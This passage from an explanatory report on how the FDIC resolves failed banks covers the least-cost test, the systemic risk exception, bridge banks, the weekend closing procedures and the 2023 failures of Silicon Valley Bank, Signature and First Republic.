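| Deposit premium | 0 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Expenses | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Left to cover deposits | 780 | 814 | 813.4 |
| Shortfall against deposits of 900 | 120 | 86 | 86.6 |
| Uninsured depositors' loss | 8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Insurance fund's loss | 112 | 86 | 80.8 |

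Both sales would cost the fund much less than liquidation. The insured-only sale wins, even though its total loss is slightly larger, because the test counts only the fund's share. When the buyer takes all the deposits, no depositor loses money and the fund bears the entire $86 million shortfall. When the buyer takes only the insured deposits, the fund and the uninsured depositors share the shortfall in proportion to their claims. The fund bears 840/900 of $86.6 million, or about $80.8 million, and the uninsured depositors lose the other $5.8 million.

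To win, a bidder for all the deposits must pay enough extra to cover the loss that uninsured depositors would otherwise take. Here the gap between the two bids is about $5.2 million. If the insured-only bid stayed at 1 percent, the premium on the full $900 million would have to rise from $9 million to about $14.2 million, or 1.57 percent. If the bidder raised its rate equally in both offers, the all-deposit bid would not match the insured-only bid until the rate reached about 5.5 percent, because each increase also lowers the insured-only bid's cost to the fund.

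A bidder might well pay more for the uninsured deposits. Many belong to businesses that also borrow and pay for other services, and a business that has just lost part of its cash is unlikely to stay. But the result depends heavily on the share of deposits that is uninsured. If only $500 million of the deposits in the example were insured, an insured-only sale at a 1 percent premium would cost the fund $50 million, and uninsured depositors would lose $40 million. A bidder for all the deposits would need to offer a 5 percent premium to match that cost. The test is thus hardest on uninsured depositors at the banks where their share is largest, which are also the banks most exposed to a run.

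The calculation also has to be finished in time for the closing. The FDIC's old cost model ran on outdated code, and staff had to enter figures from elsewhere by hand, so processing the bids often took days. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, told the European conference in October 2025 that a new model does the work in hours and handles complicated deals better. Bidders may propose deals that the FDIC has not offered, but it can consider them only if it has time to estimate their cost, so the faster model may also give it more deals to choose from.

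### Setting the test aside

The cheapest resolution for the fund could sometimes do serious damage elsewhere. If a large bank's business customers lost part of their deposits over a weekend, some could fail to pay their staff, and customers of similar banks might start withdrawing on Monday. The systemic risk exception in the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets the FDIC set aside the least-cost test to protect the financial system.

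The exception requires written recommendations from at least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, which means four of five directors and five of seven governors when every seat is filled. The Secretary of the Treasury then decides, after consulting the President. To approve the exception, the Secretary must find that the least-cost resolution would seriously harm economic conditions or financial stability, and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce that harm.

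In the example above, the exception would let the FDIC accept the all-deposit bid and spend the extra $5.2 million. The FDIC must recover any resulting loss to its fund through special charges on the banking industry. Congress receives notice of the decision, and its audit office reviews it afterwards.

The procedure requires no hearing or court order, so the officials can complete it in a weekend if they are reachable and agree. Regulators used it in March 2023 for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, a New York lender that failed two days later. But the FDIC's planners cannot count on it, because they need the consent of people outside their agency, who may first hear of the problem on Friday or Saturday.

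The exception protects depositors and other creditors of a bank already in receivership, but the bank's owners still bear their losses. The FDIC could once also put money into a failing bank to keep it open, on condition that the bank found new managers and private capital. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, abolished this "open bank assistance".

### The argument over bridge banks

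A bridge bank gives the FDIC time to find a buyer, but the bank may lose value in the meantime. Hill compared a bridge bank to a melting ice cube in his 2025 speech. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature both lost large amounts of deposits after they failed and reopened as bridge banks. A depositor at a bridge bank does not know who will own it next month and may prefer to leave. Staff have much the same reason to look for other jobs.

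Hill concluded that planning for large regional banks should aim above all for a sale over the closing weekend, with running the bank briefly while looking hard for a buyer as the second choice. His speech was partly an argument against *FDIC's Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions (2024)*, a rule the FDIC had adopted the year before that required banks with at least $100 billion in assets to plan for their own failure. The rule strongly favored using a bridge bank, and Hill, then vice chairman, had dissented from it.

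The FDIC has two reasons to plan a bridge bank even if it would prefer a sale. A weekend sale of a large bank requires a buyer that is big enough, has its regulator's approval and has had time to study the books. With only a day or two to prepare, the FDIC may not find one. Without a bridge bank, its only option would then be a payout, which would close every branch and cut off borrowers who rely on the bank for credit. A credible plan for a bridge bank may also lead to higher bids, because bidders can offer less when they know the agency must sell by Sunday night.

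The experience of 2023 is weaker evidence against bridge banks than it appears. The FDIC sets up a bridge bank when it has no acceptable buyer, so these banks tend to be the hardest to sell or the fastest to fail, and their depositors may already be leaving. Some of the value lost in 2023 would have been lost under any arrangement. Measuring what the bridge itself cost would require comparing the eventual sale with the offers the FDIC could have had on the first weekend, and those offers may not have existed for a bank that failed within a day.

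Hill's second choice requires many of the same preparations, including a charter, a chief executive and a way to keep the staff. The practical disagreement is about how much of this the banks should plan themselves, and in how much detail. Moore & Van Allen's *Changes on the Horizon for Recovery and Resolution Planning* reports that after the FDIC stopped requiring a bridge-bank strategy, most banks still described a range of outcomes in the public parts of their plans, including a weekend sale, shorter and longer bridge banks, and a payout. The banks evidently did not want to rely on finding a buyer.

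### New rules for planning and bidding

In April 2025, the FDIC exempted banks from the requirements to plan around a bridge bank and to imagine a hypothetical failure in the coming round of plans (FDIC, 2025). It wanted the plans to focus on the information needed to sell a bank over a weekend, or to run it briefly while looking for a buyer.

In June 2026 the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose a much broader rewrite. It would raise the filing threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, releasing 16 of the 48 banks covered, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). It would also cut more than half of the required content. The remaining banks would file every three years and would no longer have to propose a strategy for their own resolution. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule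 for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) notes that this would move the United States closer to the European Union, where authorities write the resolution plans using information from the banks.

The proposal would add some requirements too, mostly to help the FDIC take practical control of a bank. Banks would have to map their computer systems and state the daily cut-off times for processing deposits and loans, so that the FDIC would know when and how it could stop or redirect money moving through the bank. They would also have to identify key staff who work for both the bank and an affiliated company, since those people may be harder to retain after a failure. These details would probably be more useful to a team arriving on a Friday evening than a long description of how the bank might fail.

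Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and a member of the FDIC's board, wanted to go further. In an OCC statement (2026), he called resolution planning a compliance exercise and argued that the FDIC should put its resources into rebuilding its ability to carry out resolutions. When the comment period closed at the end of August, Bautzer (2026) reported in *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* that the cuts had won some approval but that concerns remained. One plausible worry is that a bank that no longer studies how its businesses could be separated will be harder to sell in parts if no single buyer appears. The FDIC has also excused the covered banks from filing in 2027, so its information on some of them will age while the rules change.

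The FDIC planned to test during 2026 how quickly large banks could fill the data rooms that bidders rely on, giving each bank about 30 days' notice. The June proposal would drop the expectation of such tests from the planning rule. A companion proposal would instead adjust a bank's insurance premiums if the bank can fill a data room within a set time and give the FDIC access to its systems or service providers. Whether banks respond will presumably depend on the size of the adjustment. A short-notice test also gives stronger evidence of readiness than a bank's assurance, so the reliability of the new approach would depend heavily on how the FDIC checked banks' claims.

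The FDIC has also tried to attract more bidders. In December 2025 it published template contracts for whole-bank, basic and shared-loss sales, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Provides Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026) describes. A potential bidder's lawyers can now study the terms before a failing bank is put up for sale, which saves time in an auction that may last only days.

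At the same time, the FDIC made it possible for nonbank firms to bid on pools of loans before a failing bank closes, with the receiver lending them part of the price. It had been reluctant to take such bids unless a bank was bidding alongside for the deposits. In March 2026 it withdrew its 2009 policy on the qualifications of private investors seeking to acquire failed banks (*Recission of the Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions*, 2026). Hill, who had called the bidding criteria too strict for large failures, still wanted to exclude bidders with immediate weaknesses. If a buyer admitted under looser criteria fails a few years later, the FDIC will have to resolve a larger bank than the one it sold.

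## From Friday evening to Monday morning: taking possession

By the Friday of an ordinary closing, the FDIC has chosen a deal and has a buyer ready. If the branches shut at 6 p.m. and reopen under the buyer at 9 a.m. on Monday, the closing team has 63 hours. In that time it has to take custody of the bank, establish what the bank owned and owed when it closed, and start dividing those assets and liabilities between the buyer and the receivership.

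The most detailed public account of the weekend is a June 2011 manual for the FDIC's accountants. The FDIC (2017) released its first 100 pages under the Freedom of Information Act. The manual covers the pro forma accounts, which are the failed bank's final balance sheet and the two opening balance sheets that the accountants make from it, one for the buyer and one for the receiver. Banks were failing almost every week when the FDIC wrote the manual, so it describes a routine that staff were using constantly. The software has probably changed since, but the main steps in the FDIC's current handbook are the same.

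### Setting up at the hotel

The closing team gathers near the bank while it is still open. Under the FDIC's 2003 *Claims Manual*, the laptops and server for handling deposit claims arrived at a local hotel about three days before the closing. If no FDIC employee was there to sign for them, a security firm or the hotel manager could hold them. When time was short, staff carried the machines themselves. The accountants also ship a "crash bag" of supplies and folders, and their two leaders check in at least a day before the closing.

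Those two then meet the buyer's senior managers to explain what will happen over the weekend. They also arrange a call between the buyer and the regional Federal Reserve Bank, which the FDIC has told about the closing four or five business days in advance. According to the FDIC's 2011 manual, the Reserve Bank is the only outside body the accountants may contact before the closing.

The failing bank uses the Federal Reserve to send wire transfers, receive automated payments such as wages, and order banknotes. On the call, the buyer decides which of these services to continue. It has to sign and return an agreement covering them before the bank fails, which is part of the reason customers can receive their wages on Monday.

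### Friday evening

The FDIC normally schedules a closing for the end of the bank's business day. The chartering authority revokes the bank's charter and appoints the FDIC as receiver, and the FDIC formally accepts. If the closing must happen earlier, only transactions up to that moment count. Choosing the hour can be awkward when a bank has distant branches, and the 2003 claims procedures mention remote branches that operate a day ahead of the head office.

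Once the FDIC is appointed receiver, its staff enter the building. A facilities manager arranges an orderly entry and security for the premises, then inventories the vaults, branch offices and postage meters. Other staff list the loans and secure the computers. The FDIC posts notices on the doors and on the web and informs the bank's correspondents, which are the other banks that hold accounts for it and process its payments. The law also requires a notice to creditors in a local newspaper. This notice often has to wait until Monday because the newspaper's advertising staff have gone home. FDIC staff may ask a newspaper about its deadlines and prices before the bank closes, but they must not reveal which bank they are asking about.

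In 2011 the FDIC limited how many people went in on the first night. The pro forma team sent its financial manager, its team leader, and specialists in deposits, loans and tax, plus one each for securities and subsidiaries if the bank had enough of them. The rest of the team came later. A crowd of strangers would presumably alarm the employees whose help the team needs, and most of the accountants have little to do until the bank's computers produce a final ledger.

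The financial manager and the team leader meet the bank's accounting staff that evening. They explain what they will need over the next few days and give the chief financial officer or the controller a questionnaire. A benefits manager is there to tell employees about matters such as continuing their health insurance.

Meanwhile, FDIC staff update the books for the bank's last day of business. They record transactions that the bank completed but had not yet posted, such as loan payments, withdrawals from cash machines, and deposits that tellers accepted after the daily cut-off. They also let scheduled overnight processing run. But they start nothing new, so if a customer requested a wire transfer and a bank officer approved it, but nobody sent it before the bank closed, the FDIC's accountants will not send it.

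This rule could be hard on a customer who is buying a house that evening, for example. But the claims staff cannot calculate what each depositor is owed while balances are still changing, and without a fixed cutoff an employee could favour a friend by completing one last payment.

If the buyer wants a cash count, staff at the branches oversee it and complete a signed receipt that night. The FDIC blacked out most of its instructions on confirming cash before releasing the manual. In the text it left visible, it tells staff to ask about money the bank keeps off its books, such as petty cash and vending machine takings.

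### The closing team

The receiver-in-charge and the closing manager lead the team. The receiver-in-charge refers to superiors any decision beyond his or her authority. The closing manager decides in advance how many people to bring and handles press inquiries. The 2011 manual describes 15 other functions under these two.

The financial manager runs the pro forma team and makes the final decisions on the accounts. The claims agent-in-charge makes sure insured depositors get their money. A branch coordinator organizes the work outside the head office, with the help of branch managers, who seem to be FDIC staff assigned to individual branches. They send the accountants the tellers' count sheets and the cash reports from the machines. The accountants tell an investigator if they find anything unusual. An ombudsman answers questions from depositors, borrowers and employees.

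The size of the team depends mainly on the bank's assets and deposits, its number of branches and the type of deal. As a rough minimum, if the FDIC fills all 17 listed functions and sends one person to each branch, it needs about 20 people for a three-branch bank such as Community Bank and Trust – West Georgia, and 39 for United Fidelity, which had 22 branches. The real teams are probably larger, because many of the people filling those functions lead teams of their own, although one person may do two jobs at a small closing. The claims team alone can be sizeable. In 2003, the FDIC's claims software had log-ins for up to 10 administrators and 35 other users, and staff had to arrange more for a large closing.

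Some of these people are contractors. The pro forma team may be a few FDIC experts and a larger group from an outside firm. FDIC staff review the contractors' work but generally do not supervise them directly, so staff who find errors in a folder return it to the contractors' team leader.

### Saturday and Sunday: the final accounts

On Saturday morning the accountants obtain the bank's final general ledger, the master record of all its accounts. In the version they load into their software, assets are positive numbers, while debts and the owners' equity are negative, so the whole list should add up to zero:

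assets − liabilities − equity = 0

The accountants then match each of the bank's accounts to one of the FDIC's standard account numbers. They group related accounts in a "jacket", a folder that holds the evidence for the balance. The jacket has to show what the bank used each account for, who owes the money or is owed it, and who will own the account after the sale. At least two more senior members of the team review each jacket.

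The accountants have better evidence for some items than for others. For the bank's money at other banks, they request statements as of the closing date. They check securities with the firms that hold them, and FDIC staff in Washington supply current prices. Those prices determine what the buyer pays for the securities it takes and the value at which the receiver records the rest. For unpaid bills, repossessed cars or money that employees owe the bank, the accountants usually rely mainly on a schedule from the bank's own staff, which they compare with the ledger.

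Some corrections are small and predictable. If the bank's data processor has already added interest through Sunday, for example, the accountants remove the interest for the days after the closing date.

Subsidiaries complicate the work because only the bank has failed. A bank may own a mortgage company, a hotel or a golf course, and each remains a separate legal entity without a receiver. The FDIC controls each subsidiary through the bank's ownership stake, and can either sell the whole company to the buyer or keep it and appoint new officers. If the accountants can't confirm a subsidiary's balances in time, they use the information they have and correct it later, so that the subsidiary doesn't delay the work on the bank.

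After confirming a balance, the accountants assign it to the buyer or the receiver, or split it between them, as the purchase agreement requires. They cannot depart from the agreement without a formal amendment. A senior official of the buyer reviews the results, and the two sides go through the finished accounts at an exit meeting.

The FDIC wants a "reasonably accurate" balance sheet as soon as practical after the closing, and does not regard this work as an audit. Once the receiver's opening entries are in its ledger, nobody changes them. The FDIC records later discoveries as separate adjustments, which lets the accountants finish in days.

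### The payment to the buyer

The financial manager also uses the final balance sheet to calculate how much money changes hands. For a whole-bank sale the sum is roughly:

payment to the buyer = deposits and other debts taken on − (book value of assets bought − discount) − deposit premium

In the earlier example of an all-deposit sale, the buyer takes on $900 million of deposits, buys $1,000 million of assets at a $190 million discount and pays a $9 million premium. The FDIC therefore owes the buyer 900 − (1,000 − 190) − 9, or $81 million, which the agency can wire on the first business day.

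The accountants normally adjust this calculation for any loans the bank has written off since the date of the figures the buyer bid on. If the bank wrote off $4 million, the book value of the assets would fall to $996 million and the payment would rise to $85 million. But the buyer presumably allowed for those bad loans when it asked for its discount, so it would be compensated twice for the same loss. The accountants therefore put the $4 million back on the books, which returns the payment to $81 million.

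### Working out who is insured

In an insured-only sale or a payout, the FDIC also has to find out how much of each customer's money is within the insurance limit.

The procedure in the FDIC's 2003 manual starts with a download of every deposit account. The claims staff compare the totals with the bank's own reports and look for the cause of any difference. They add cashier's checks and other official checks that the bank has issued but not yet paid, because these also count as deposits. Software then groups the accounts that appear to belong to the same owner in the same ownership category, and staff correct the groups by hand.

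Suppose a customer has $180,000 in savings and $60,000 in checking, both in her name alone. She also holds an uncashed $40,000 cashier's check, payable to herself, which she withdrew on Friday afternoon. Her total is $280,000, of which $30,000 is uninsured. If the claims staff overlook the check, she appears to be fully insured. Staff usually begin processing these checks on Friday night, and according to the manual, this work can "make or break" a closing. At some banks the only record of the checks was a pile of tissue-paper copies.

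The insurance coverage of some accounts remains uncertain. For example, a trust account may qualify for more insurance than the bank's records show. The FDIC can transfer such an account to the buyer with a hold on the part that may be uninsured, then release the hold when the customer produces the documents. Staff interview these customers in person or by telephone, with translators if necessary. The FDIC therefore expects its first estimate of uninsured deposits to change.

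### What larger banks must prepare in advance

Over a weekend, staff can correct the groups by hand at a bank with a few thousand accounts, but not at one with millions. The FDIC has therefore required larger banks to do part of the work before they are in trouble.

The first of its two main rules, section 360.9 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (12 CFR 360.9), dates from 2008. As adopted, it covers banks with at least $2 billion in domestic deposits and either 250,000 deposit accounts or $20 billion in total assets. These banks must be able to supply their deposit and customer data in a standard format and automatically place provisional holds on part of the money in large accounts. A failed bank can then reopen on the next business day, with most of the money available, while the FDIC works out the exact insured amounts. United Fidelity had $5.9 billion in assets, so the rule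 would have applied to it only if it had at least 250,000 deposit accounts.

In 2016 the FDIC adopted the second, stricter rule, Part 370 of the same title, for banks with two million or more deposit accounts. Their computer systems must be able to calculate the insured and uninsured amounts in each account within 24 hours of the FDIC's appointment as receiver. The systems must also be able to block access to money until the calculation is finished, and then deduct the uninsured part. If one of these banks failed at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the FDIC should have most of the figures by Saturday evening.

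The exceptions are mainly accounts whose real owners the bank doesn't know. A broker may deposit money for hundreds of clients in a single account and keep the client list in its own records. In 2003 the FDIC found that such deposits could take many months to sort out, because it had to rely on each broker for the information. Part 370 allows the bank to leave some of these records with the broker or another third party, so the FDIC still has to collect them after the bank fails.

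Both rules save time. The data that section 360.9 requires lets the FDIC do the calculation on its own machines. Under Part 370, the bank's system does the calculation instead, so during the weekend after the bank fails, the FDIC depends on that system working properly and on people who know how to operate it.

### The old staff and computers

The closing team depends on the failed bank's employees from the first evening. The accountants arrive with a list of those they expect to be most useful, drawn up with help from FDIC colleagues already working at the bank. On Saturday they go through the ledger with key employees and find a contact for each account. Several FDIC teams may want the same few bookkeepers at once, so the receiver-in-charge decides whose questions come first.

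The failed bank's staff have just lost their employer. The FDIC pays them through a contractor until the buyer hires them or the receivership no longer needs them, and a personnel and payroll manager handles their timesheets. Regular pay and the hope of a job with the buyer probably explain much of their cooperation. Most of their tasks are also familiar. The FDIC's loan specialist tells key staff to keep processing and balancing accounts as before.

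The computers also stay in use. The FDIC's information technology team downloads the data it needs from the bank or from the outside company that runs its systems, and the specialists collect manuals, software agreements and lists of data fields. As receiver, the FDIC can hold technology companies to their contracts even if a clause would let them cancel because the bank had failed. By 2011, contractors approved by the FDIC were also ready to support a failed bank's main banking software.

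If the receiver keeps some of the loans, borrowers may continue to make payments through the failed bank's office. The FDIC commonly sets up a temporary loan-servicing operation there and leaves an officer in charge until it sells the loans or moves them to another servicer. The buyer's staff can therefore be serving the bank's customers in the same building where the receiver's staff are collecting debts.

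### What is finished by Monday

Depositors see the quickest part of the process. The approximate times below come from the FDIC's 2011 manual, its 2003 claims procedures and its current handbook, except for the last time, which reflects buyers' usual practice.

| Task | Usual completion |
|---|---|
| Legal control of the bank | At the appointment on Friday |
| Custody of the premises, cash and records | Friday night |
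| Branches open under the buyer | Saturday or Monday |
| Opening balance sheets | Within days of the closing |
| Detailed reconciliation of the deposit records | Within about 45 days |
| Settlement of differences with the buyer | Up to 364 days |
| Transfer of accounts to the buyer's computers | Often several months |

The FDIC can reopen the branches early because customers need only a small part of this work. A depositor needs an accurate balance, a working card and someone to cash a check, but does not need to know whether the buyer or the receiver owns the hotel. If the accountants later find that the buyer took over a loan it should not have, the buyer and the receiver can exchange money without closing a branch.

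The buyer faces some uncertainty during the long settlement period, while it and the FDIC correct balances, deal with newly discovered assets and debts, and return some assets to the receiver. The buyer accepts this partly because the FDIC is a government agency with an insurance fund. A private seller that might run out of money would have more trouble persuading a buyer to open the bank first and settle later.

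### How a closing goes wrong

Bookkeeping errors are the easiest problem to detect. The ledger does not add up to zero on Saturday morning, or the total in the deposit download differs from the one in the bank's reports. Staff then look for a missing batch of transactions or an account entered twice. They don't have to resolve every discrepancy before the bank reopens. Under the FDIC's 2003 procedures, the claims agent-in-charge could go ahead with an unexplained difference if finding it would take too long or cost too much. Some depositors might then have the wrong insured amount for a few weeks, until the detailed reconciliation found the error.

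Records can be missing without affecting the totals. An accountant may find a balance that matches the ledger but has no invoices or contracts to support it. An unrecorded official check may come in for payment weeks later. The law protects the receiver from some of the consequences. For example, a borrower who claims that the bank secretly agreed to cancel a loan generally can't rely on that agreement against the FDIC unless the bank properly documented it. But this protection doesn't help the FDIC find assets it doesn't know about.

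False records are worse, because the bank's own staff supply so much of the evidence. If the people who falsified a ledger also prepare the schedules for the closing team, the schedules will match the ledger. The accountants are more likely to detect the fraud if they can check with an outsider, such as a correspondent bank or the firm that holds the securities. In a fraud case, the FDIC therefore has to treat even the most helpful employees with some suspicion, which slows the work.

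When employees stay away, the first sign is usually a delay, because there is no one to contact about an account or the person who understands the loan system does not answer the phone. Contractors can replace an ordinary bookkeeper fairly easily, but they can't know why the bank has been using a suspense account (a temporary account for unexplained items) for six years. Before the closing, the FDIC tries to identify where the bank depends on what particular employees know. If it has had little warning, it may find out only when the accountants start asking questions.

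Late changes to the purchase agreement can also cause trouble. Each sale has its own terms, and the accountants need those terms settled before they divide the assets. If the lawyers are still changing the agreement on Friday night, the team may assign a group of loans to the buyer and then have to move it back on Sunday.

Failing to secure the computers can do damage faster than any of these. The FDIC may learn of it when a download does not arrive, or when a payment nobody on the closing team knew about goes out. The rule against sending unfinished wire transfers works only if the team controls the system that sends them. Guards at the head office may not be enough, since the servers may belong to an outside company in another state and an employee may be able to log in from home.

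A bank has some protection against this because its payments have to pass through other institutions. The Federal Reserve has known about the closing for days, and the correspondent banks hear of it soon after the FDIC takes possession. They can query or stop a suspicious transfer even if the person who ordered it still has a valid password. But an employee who copies the customer files that evening doesn't need another bank to process anything, and the FDIC can't undo that by reversing a ledger entry.

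## Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023: a closure with one day's warning

In March 2023 the FDIC took over Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) one day after learning that the bank might fail, with no buyer and little of its usual preparation. The case is the best evidence of what the FDIC can do over a weekend with almost no time to prepare.

SVB, based in Santa Clara, California, mainly served technology and health care start-ups and the funds that invested in them. At the end of 2022 it had $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits, according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. SVB's assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose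 in 2022.

About 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC releases analysis of 2023 bank failures* (2026). A start-up that raises $10 million and keeps it in one account is far over the $250,000 insurance limit.

### Wednesday evening to Friday morning

On Wednesday 8 March, after the stock market closed, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of about $1.8 billion. It planned to raise about $2.25 billion, mostly by selling new shares. The company wanted to show that it could cover the loss, but many customers concluded that the bank was in trouble. Several venture capital firms advised the start-ups they had invested in to withdraw their money.

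On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of the deposits SVB held at the end of 2022. Washington Mutual, a larger bank, had lost less than half as much over about ten days in 2008. SVB ended Thursday with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, according to the California regulator's order taking possession of the bank.

The FDIC learned on Thursday that the bank might fail. That night, SVB and the Federal Reserve tried to arrange enough collateral for the bank to borrow what it needed. On Friday morning, SVB told the Federal Reserve that it expected customers to withdraw about $100 billion more that day, as Michael Barr, the governor then in charge of bank supervision, later told Congress. Together with Thursday's withdrawals, that would have been about 80 percent of the bank's year-end deposits.

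The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, SVB's chartering authority, could not wait until Friday evening to close the bank, because SVB did not have the cash to meet its customers' withdrawal orders for one more business day. Even if it had found more cash, it would have paid the fastest customers in full and left fewer assets for the others. The department closed SVB before noon New York time on Friday 10 March and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

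The early closure gave the FDIC a few more hours than usual before Monday. But it also cut customers off in the middle of a working day, when they were trying to pay suppliers and staff, and left them the whole weekend to worry.

### A temporary bank for the insured deposits

With no buyer, the FDIC used one of its fallbacks and created the Deposit Insurance National Bank of Santa Clara, to which it transferred all of SVB's insured deposits. The FDIC promised insured depositors access to their money by Monday morning. Uninsured depositors would receive an advance dividend within the next week and a certificate for the rest of their claim, but the FDIC did not say how large the dividend would be.

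This arrangement would have been reasonable for a bank whose customers were mostly households, but at SVB it covered about 6 percent of deposits by value. A company with $10 million in the bank and a $600,000 payroll due on Wednesday could count on $250,000. The FDIC had legal control of SVB and could lawfully pay insured depositors within hours, but neither helped most of the bank's business customers much.

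### The weekend search for a buyer

The FDIC asked for bids over the weekend and set a Sunday deadline. Martin Gruenberg, then its chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee later that month that the agency had received two offers. One was invalid because the bidder's board had not approved it. The FDIC calculated that the other would cost more than liquidating the bank.

Bidders had about a day to value SVB, which had more than $200 billion in assets. Bidders for the small bank that the FDIC's auditors called Institution C probably had 10 days or more. SVB's bonds were easy to price, but its loans to start-ups and investment funds were not, and bidders also had to guess how many customers would stay. Banks have since told the FDIC that it is hard to bid with so little warning.

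The FDIC also lacked information that it should have had by then. SVB had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022, and had left out potential buyers for all or parts of the bank and how much cash it would need in a crisis. The FDIC normally takes about four months to review such a plan and had not finished. The staff of the Division of Resolutions and Receiverships, who handle most failures, received the plan on Thursday 9 March, the day before the closure, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General.

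The least-cost test was probably another obstacle. Only 6 percent of deposits were insured, so in a liquidation the fund would have borne about 6 percent of the shortfall, or $1.2 billion if the shortfall was $20 billion. A buyer that wanted all the deposits could not have left the fund with a larger loss than that. It would have had to absorb almost $19 billion itself, which no bank would do for customers who were already leaving.

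The Bank of England did find a buyer for SVB's UK subsidiary that weekend, selling it to HSBC for £1 before it opened on Monday. The subsidiary was a separate company with about £7 billion of deposits. HSBC could have survived badly misjudging its value, whereas few American banks could have survived the same mistake about the parent.

### Sunday's exception and Monday's bridge bank

On Sunday 12 March the Treasury Secretary approved the systemic risk exception for SVB and, in a separate decision, for Signature Bank in New York. Officials had prepared the case in about two days. According to GAO, staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve questioned companies and market participants and analysed banks' liquidity, and Treasury staff studied public financial filings. That evening the agencies announced that depositors at both banks would have access to all their money on Monday. The Federal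 Reserve also announced a new lending programme for other banks.

Withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed the following week and stabilized the week after. GAO concluded that the government's actions had probably helped prevent further instability, though it could not tell what would have happened without the exception. The Federal Reserve's lending programme started at the same time, so the effect of the deposit guarantee is hard to isolate.

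On Monday 13 March SVB reopened as Silicon Valley Bridge Bank, with all the deposits and substantially all the assets. Its chief executive was Tim Mayopoulos, who had run the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The bridge bank replaced the Deposit Insurance National Bank, which had existed for one weekend.

Many customers left anyway. Both SVB and Signature lost half of their deposits in three business days, according to an FDIC (2026) staff study published in May and quoted in Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank*. Only about half of the money that left SVB was withdrawn on Thursday, and the bank was closed for most of Friday, so much of the rest probably left on Monday, after the government had guaranteed it. A finance director who had just spent a weekend unable to make payroll had good reason to open an account elsewhere, even though the money was safe.

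The FDIC sold the bridge bank on Sunday 26 March to First Citizens, the bank that bought United Fidelity in 2026. First Citizens bought about $72 billion of loans at a discount of $16.5 billion and took on about $56 billion of deposits, less than half of the roughly $119 billion SVB held when it closed. The receiver kept about $90 billion of securities and other assets. SVB's 17 branches opened under First Citizens the next day.

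The FDIC therefore used the two weeks after the closure to do work it ordinarily does beforehand. Bidders had time to study the loans, and more of them took part, but the deposits that made the bank attractive were meanwhile shrinking.

### Signature and First Republic

Signature Bank had about $110 billion in assets and $89 billion in deposits at the end of 2022. It lent mainly against commercial property and did a lot of business with cryptocurrency companies. Depositors began a run on the bank on Friday 10 March, after SVB had closed, and by the FDIC's account they withdrew about a fifth of its deposits within hours. The FDIC, Signature's main federal supervisor, learned that day that the bank might fail. New York's Department of Financial Services closed it on Sunday 12 March.

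Signature's depositors had a much easier weekend than SVB's, although the FDIC had only one more day of warning than it had for SVB. The Treasury Secretary approved the exception on the day Signature closed, so the FDIC could put all of the deposits into a bridge bank at once. The branches opened on Monday, so no customer lost a business day of access. On 20 March the FDIC sold substantially all of the deposits and some of the loans to Flagstar Bank.

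First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers, failed more slowly. Its depositors also began withdrawing their money on 10 March. On 16 March, 11 large banks deposited $30 billion with it to show confidence in it. First Republic would otherwise have lost nearly half of its deposits within days, according to American Banker. In late April the bank reported that customers had withdrawn about $100 billion in the first quarter, and its share price collapsed.

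The FDIC began offering First Republic to buyers on Thursday 27 April, while the bank was still open, and bidding continued over the weekend. California's regulator closed the bank early on Monday 1 May, once there was a buyer, and JPMorgan Chase took over all the deposits and substantially all the assets the same day. The bank's 84 offices opened as usual that morning. The FDIC did not need a bridge bank or the systemic risk exception.

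The FDIC Office of Inspector General compared the FDIC's model timeline for a large bank with what happened. The last row of this table, the time from closure to sale, comes from the dates above.

| Phase | Model | SVB | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 270 days | 323 days | 345 days | None |
| Heightened monitoring | 180 days | None | None | 48 days |
| Runway | Up to 90 days | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |
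| Closure to sale | Not included | 16 days | 8 days | Same day |

The FDIC had been watching SVB and Signature for longer than the model required, but neither bank went through the period of heightened monitoring in which the first steps towards a sale are taken. The FDIC had no useful warning until customers were already withdrawing their money.

The 48 days of heightened monitoring probably explain much of why First Republic's sale went more smoothly. The staff who handle most failures had seen the bank's third resolution plan and had time to write their usual guide to the closing. Potential buyers had been reading about the bank's troubles for seven weeks. The least-cost test may also have been easier to pass, since many uninsured depositors had already left, so the insurance fund would have borne more of the loss in a liquidation.

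JPMorgan was also an unusual buyer because it was the largest bank in the country and had taken over Washington Mutual overnight in 2008. If First Republic had needed a buyer on the same weekend as SVB and Signature, four days might not have been enough.

### What the failures cost

Protecting uninsured depositors at SVB and Signature cost $16.7 billion by the latest estimate. Orrick's *FDIC approves interim final rule on collection of special assessment* (2025) dates the figure to September 2025, and Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) still used it at the end of July 2026. The figure is the loss uninsured depositors would have borne without the exception, so it excludes the fund's losses on insured deposits.

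The estimate has fallen a good deal. In March 2024 the FDIC put the total loss at the two banks at $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion came from the exception. It revises these figures as it sells the banks' remaining assets and pays their debts (Federal Register, 2025). If the $3.3 billion that did not come from the exception has not changed since 2024, the two failures together have cost about $20 billion. At the time of the sale, the FDIC estimated that SVB alone would cost about $20 billion. It put the cost of First Republic's failure at about $13 billion.

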